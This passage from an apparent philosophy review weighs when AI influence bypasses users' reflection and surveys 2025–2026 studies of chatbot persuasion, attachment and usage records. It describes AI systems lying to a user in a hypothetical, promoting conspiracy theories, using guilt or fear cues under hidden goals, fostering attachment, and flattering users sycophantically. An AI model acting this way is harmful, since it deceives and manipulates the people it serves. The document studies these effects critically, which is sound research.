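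In a later paper, *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias argue that determinism would not make perfect prediction possible in a world with laws like ours, and conclude that arguments relying on a manipulator like Diana fail. De Marco and Cyr reply that people often control one another without predicting perfectly. This seems right. For example, a company that wants to influence millions of users only needs to predict them well on average.

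The account also doesn't distinguish influences by the path they take. If a teacher tries one honest explanation after another until her pupil understands why a theorem is true, her decision to teach him is a very stable cause of his belief, since she would have found another explanation if the first had failed. A flatterer who adapts just as persistently could be an equally stable cause of a belief. Path-specific effects distinguish the two, because the teacher's influence goes through the pupil's reflection. But these effects don't show whether anyone intended the result, which matters most to manipulator-focused theorists.

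### Deciding what counts as reflection

Before we can estimate any of these effects, we need to decide which mental events belong to R. Klenk gives the example of someone who prompts an AI system to make people feel guilty so that they donate to charity. The guilt seems to bypass their deliberation, but guilt can also be how a person notices that she has neglected somebody. The influence on the donation runs through reflection if we count guilt as part of R, and around reflection if we give guilt a separate node. Both graphs could fit the data equally well. De Marco's definition of bypassing helps a little, because we can ask whether the donor had any chance to judge that her guilt was unwarranted and let it fade.

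An influence can go through reflection and still be manipulative. Suppose the chatbot falsely tells Nora that her brother has hired a nanny. She may reason faultlessly, by standards she has held for years, and conclude that he doesn't need her. A graph with only M, S, R and V would count this as the best kind of influence. To exclude it, the graph also needs to represent whether her belief is true and whether the system gains from her being wrong. Sahbane (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tried something similar in two simple games by removing the paths that gave an agent an incentive to deceive. The lie may excuse Nora even though it did not bypass her reflection, since people are often not to blame for acting on false information they had good reason to believe.

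A remaining problem is that the worked example treats the standards a user would have had without the message as her own, even though those standards also have causes. Suppose Paul starts using a chatbot a year after the scientists changed him. On a graph that begins with his first conversation, the implanted standards would count as his. We could extend the graph back to the operation, but we would then have to decide whether living by those standards for a year had made them his own, and bypassing theorists have not yet explained how to tell.

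## Trials and usage records of AI influence on beliefs and values

In 2025 and 2026, several research teams measured how much conversations with AI systems change people. Most looked at beliefs, such as support for a policy, or single choices, such as whether to sign a petition. Either can change while a person's values stay the same. For example, a man who has always cared about poor families may support a rent cap because a chatbot convinces him that it would help them.

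### Political beliefs

The largest trials, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), involved 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked for an average of nine minutes to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated the statement again. In the average condition, participants ended up 9.4 percentage points closer to the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the initial effect.

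Early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, but this has changed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

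Because the researchers assigned people to the different conversations at random, we can be confident that the conversations caused these changes. But they paid participants to take part, so we can't tell from the trials how often chatbots change opinions in ordinary life.

### Reasons, or too many claims to check

These chatbots probably persuade people by giving them reasons. In the 2025 trials, the most effective instruction to the model was to provide facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the conversation to the participant added less than half a point, and reframing the issue in moral terms worked less well than the simple instruction.

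*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports a similar pattern for moral dilemmas. An AI system's recommendations influenced people about as much as social pressure from other people did, but only if the system explained its reasoning. However, many participants who got explanations mentioned the AI's intellectual superiority in interviews, so they may have been deferring to it as well as weighing its explanations.

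The case against is that the AI gave people more information than they could assess. In the trials with debaters, it replied in under a second with about 294 words, and it made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation of 14 minutes. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed for another group, it made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than coached debaters. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

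Even the limited AI moved people by almost ten points, so its speed and volume accounted for less than a third of the full effect. The limit reduced both the pace and the number of claims, so we can't tell whether people resisted more because they had time to think or because they received fewer claims. A trial that slowed the AI down without reducing the number of claims would help separate these explanations.

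Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open why a larger number of claims is more persuasive. If each claim adds a little weight, or one of many strikes the listener as important, she is using her judgment. It is less clear that she is doing so if the number of claims alone makes the case look strong, although she may have learned from experience that well-informed people are often right. The AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' did, which is modest evidence that listeners reflected, because attitudes that people form without much thought tend to fade faster.

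In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. When the model was a version of GPT-4o that lacked most of its safeguards, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 after arguments for it and fell by 12.1 after arguments against it. The study had no comparison group without a persuasive conversation, but earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in belief among people who talked to an AI about something else.

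When the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracies but not significantly worse at debunking them. In the political trials, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The results probably differ because there is plenty of true material on both sides of most policy questions, but very little in favour of most conspiracy theories.

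Even if their reflection worked normally, someone whom a chatbot has misled in this way may have the same excuse as Nora when her chatbot lies about a nanny. The participants remained open to reasons. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, their belief in the theory fell below its starting level. But they had this conversation soon after the first, before they could build much on the new belief.

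### Petitions and donations

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether a chatbot could get people to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a control group that talked to an AI about a neutral topic. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website.

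The conversations increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, and changed opinions mostly among people who did not. So the chatbot often seems to have prompted people to act on attitudes they already had. Mele's NFMR would not excuse these people, because their old values allowed them to sign.

The second experiment compared eight strategies, including emotional appeals, warnings about future regret and help with planning how to act. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. A strategy's effect on opinions did not correlate significantly with its effect on signing. The researchers could easily have missed a real correlation, because they compared only eight strategies and all had fairly similar effects on signing, but we still shouldn't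 assume that whatever changes opinions also changes behaviour.

The team that tested the debaters ran another experiment in which each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

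*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no difference in donations between people who discussed the decision with an AI, with another person or with nobody. Yet participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The result may differ from that of the Save the Children experiment because the model in that experiment was explicitly instructed to raise money, while Maier's participants were talking to an adviser.

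Akbulut and colleagues examined emotional pressure more closely in nine studies of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, and in one condition they also told it to use manipulative techniques. With that instruction, 30.3% of its replies in the policy studies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to guilt, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. In most comparisons, the extra cues made no significant difference to what participants believed or did.

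Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting.

### Moral verdicts and value priorities

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of scenarios on a nine-point scale. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. The chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Two weeks later, the average rating had risen from 3.2 to 4.7 where the chatbot argued for strictness and fallen from 7.5 to 7.0 where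 it argued for leniency. The average did not change significantly for scenarios that participants had rated but not discussed in moral terms.

A weakness of this design is that the chatbot pushed high and low ratings towards the middle, where they would tend to drift by chance when people rate the same thing twice. Teng and colleagues report analyses that rule out chance drift as the explanation, but pushing some participants' ratings away from the middle would be a more convincing test. The title also goes too far in describing the result as a change in values, because someone who comes to think less badly of one manager may care about fairness as much as she did before.

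*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) came closer to measuring values. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults wrote advice for somebody with a dilemma, then completed a version of a standard questionnaire about how much values such as achievement, tradition and concern for others matter to them. Before writing advice in the second round, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed text by an AI. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending an action or arguing for any values.

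The conversations led people to give their own interests more priority relative to their ties to others. The difference from the control group was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, a small to medium effect. It came mainly from higher ratings of personal success and power, and participants did not report caring much less about other people. The difference had disappeared by the next dilemma, a few minutes later.

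The cause of the shift is unclear. Participants who talked to a chatbot spent nearly four minutes longer on the task, so extra time thinking about the dilemma may have contributed. How much they liked or trusted the chatbot did not predict how far they shifted. However, their advice echoed the words and ideas of their conversation, which suggests that they took in what the chatbot raised.

Rahman and colleagues distinguish the priorities that are active during a decision from a person's lasting hierarchy of values, which usually takes years to change. They found a change only in the active priorities. Such a change could affect a decision someone makes immediately afterwards, as Nora does when she refuses her brother within the hour. But the trial provides no evidence of lasting change like Paul's.

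### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial most like Nora's case. For a month, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it act warm and eager for a relationship with some participants, and formal and distant with others. They also varied whether people discussed personal or political topics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

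People who had a warm chatbot were sadder when conversations ended than those who had a distant one (by 6 points out of 100) and keener to seek AI companionship in future (by nearly 6 points). They were also more inclined to see the AI as a friend rather than a tool. At first, participants found the warm chatbot 11 points more engaging than the distant one, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. They never found it more helpful. Whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, so the attachment seems to have come more from warmth than from personalisation.

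About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who had a warm chatbot instead of a distant one, about one more person followed this pattern. Someone who follows it may have acquired something closer to a craving than to a value in Mele's thin sense. If she also regrets how much time she spends on the chatbot, she resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict more than she resembles Beth.

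The trial did not examine whether participants' other values changed. Warm chatbots had no detectable effect on loneliness or social connection, which might have changed if participants had withdrawn from their families as Nora did. The main comparison is between two sorts of chatbot, so it doesn't measure the effect of either against having none. The researchers also studied 1,506 other people who had only one conversation, and a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on their wish for AI companionship a month later. But they did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them.

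### What happens in ordinary use

Records of real conversations can show how often worrying patterns arise outside paid experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality in 0.076% of conversations. They also found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as a conspiracy theory, in 0.048%, and signs that a user had acted against her own values in 0.018%. Some people sent a romantic partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and soon regretted it because the message didn't sound like them.

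These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. The rates were much higher for some topics. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

Claude most often risked distorting people's beliefs by flattering them, emphatically confirming what they already suspected. Users often asked it to do this. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for distortion received more approval than average. A company that trains its models on such ratings may therefore encourage flattery unintentionally.

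Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in which Claude had clearly distorted a user's value judgments. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they relied on users to express regret or recognise the harm within the same conversation. That method can detect people who still judge by their old standards, but it would have missed Beth, whose standards changed along with her values and who was delighted with the result.

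Usage records also can't show that a chatbot caused a belief, since the user may have held it before the conversation. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which analyses 185 reports from users and people who knew them, has the same limitation. The chatbot had validated the user's beliefs in 31.9% of the reports and challenged them in only 1.6%. People with bad experiences are more likely to send in such reports, so we can't infer from these figures how common the experiences are.

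*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes an experiment on the effects of flattery, in which 800 people talked to one of two versions of GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. The paper reports that people who talked to the flattering version were less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the AI than those who talked to the critical one. Part of this difference may come from the criticism rather than the flattery.

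### How the studies compare with the six checks

The table sorts the studies by the six checks for whether an influence bypassed a user's reflection and could excuse her.

| Check | Studies that measured it, at least partly | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| **Did a value change?** | Rahman and colleagues: priorities before and after. Kirk and colleagues: wish for AI companionship | Lasting change in users' other values |
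| **Is the change central?** | Kirk and colleagues: attachment and social health | What users would give up for a new value |
| **Could she assess it before acting?** | Hackenburg and colleagues, in the trials with debaters: speed and length of messages. Akbulut and colleagues: false urgency. Sharma and colleagues: whether users pushed back | Whether people used the opportunity they had |
| **Did she use older standards?** | Rahman and colleagues: a record of earlier priorities | Whether people judged by those priorities |
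| **Can she drop it once she knows how it arose?** | Costello and colleagues: beliefs after a correction. Sharma and colleagues: expressions of regret | Whether people can drop a value |
| **Did she consent?** | None | Whether users agreed to a change in their values |

The 2025 political trials, the petition experiments, and the studies of moral verdicts, advice and flattery covered none of the six, although some of them are strong evidence of influence on beliefs or choices. Agreeing to take part in a study is not consenting to new values, and some of the researchers concealed what they were measuring until the end.

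None of these studies found anyone whose values a chatbot had completely replaced, but they could easily have missed such a person. The trial that measured a broad range of values lasted about half an hour, and the month-long trial did not measure them. Researchers could give people the values questionnaire before and after months of conversation with a chatbot, and again after explaining how the chatbot had influenced them. They would also need a comparison group without a chatbot.
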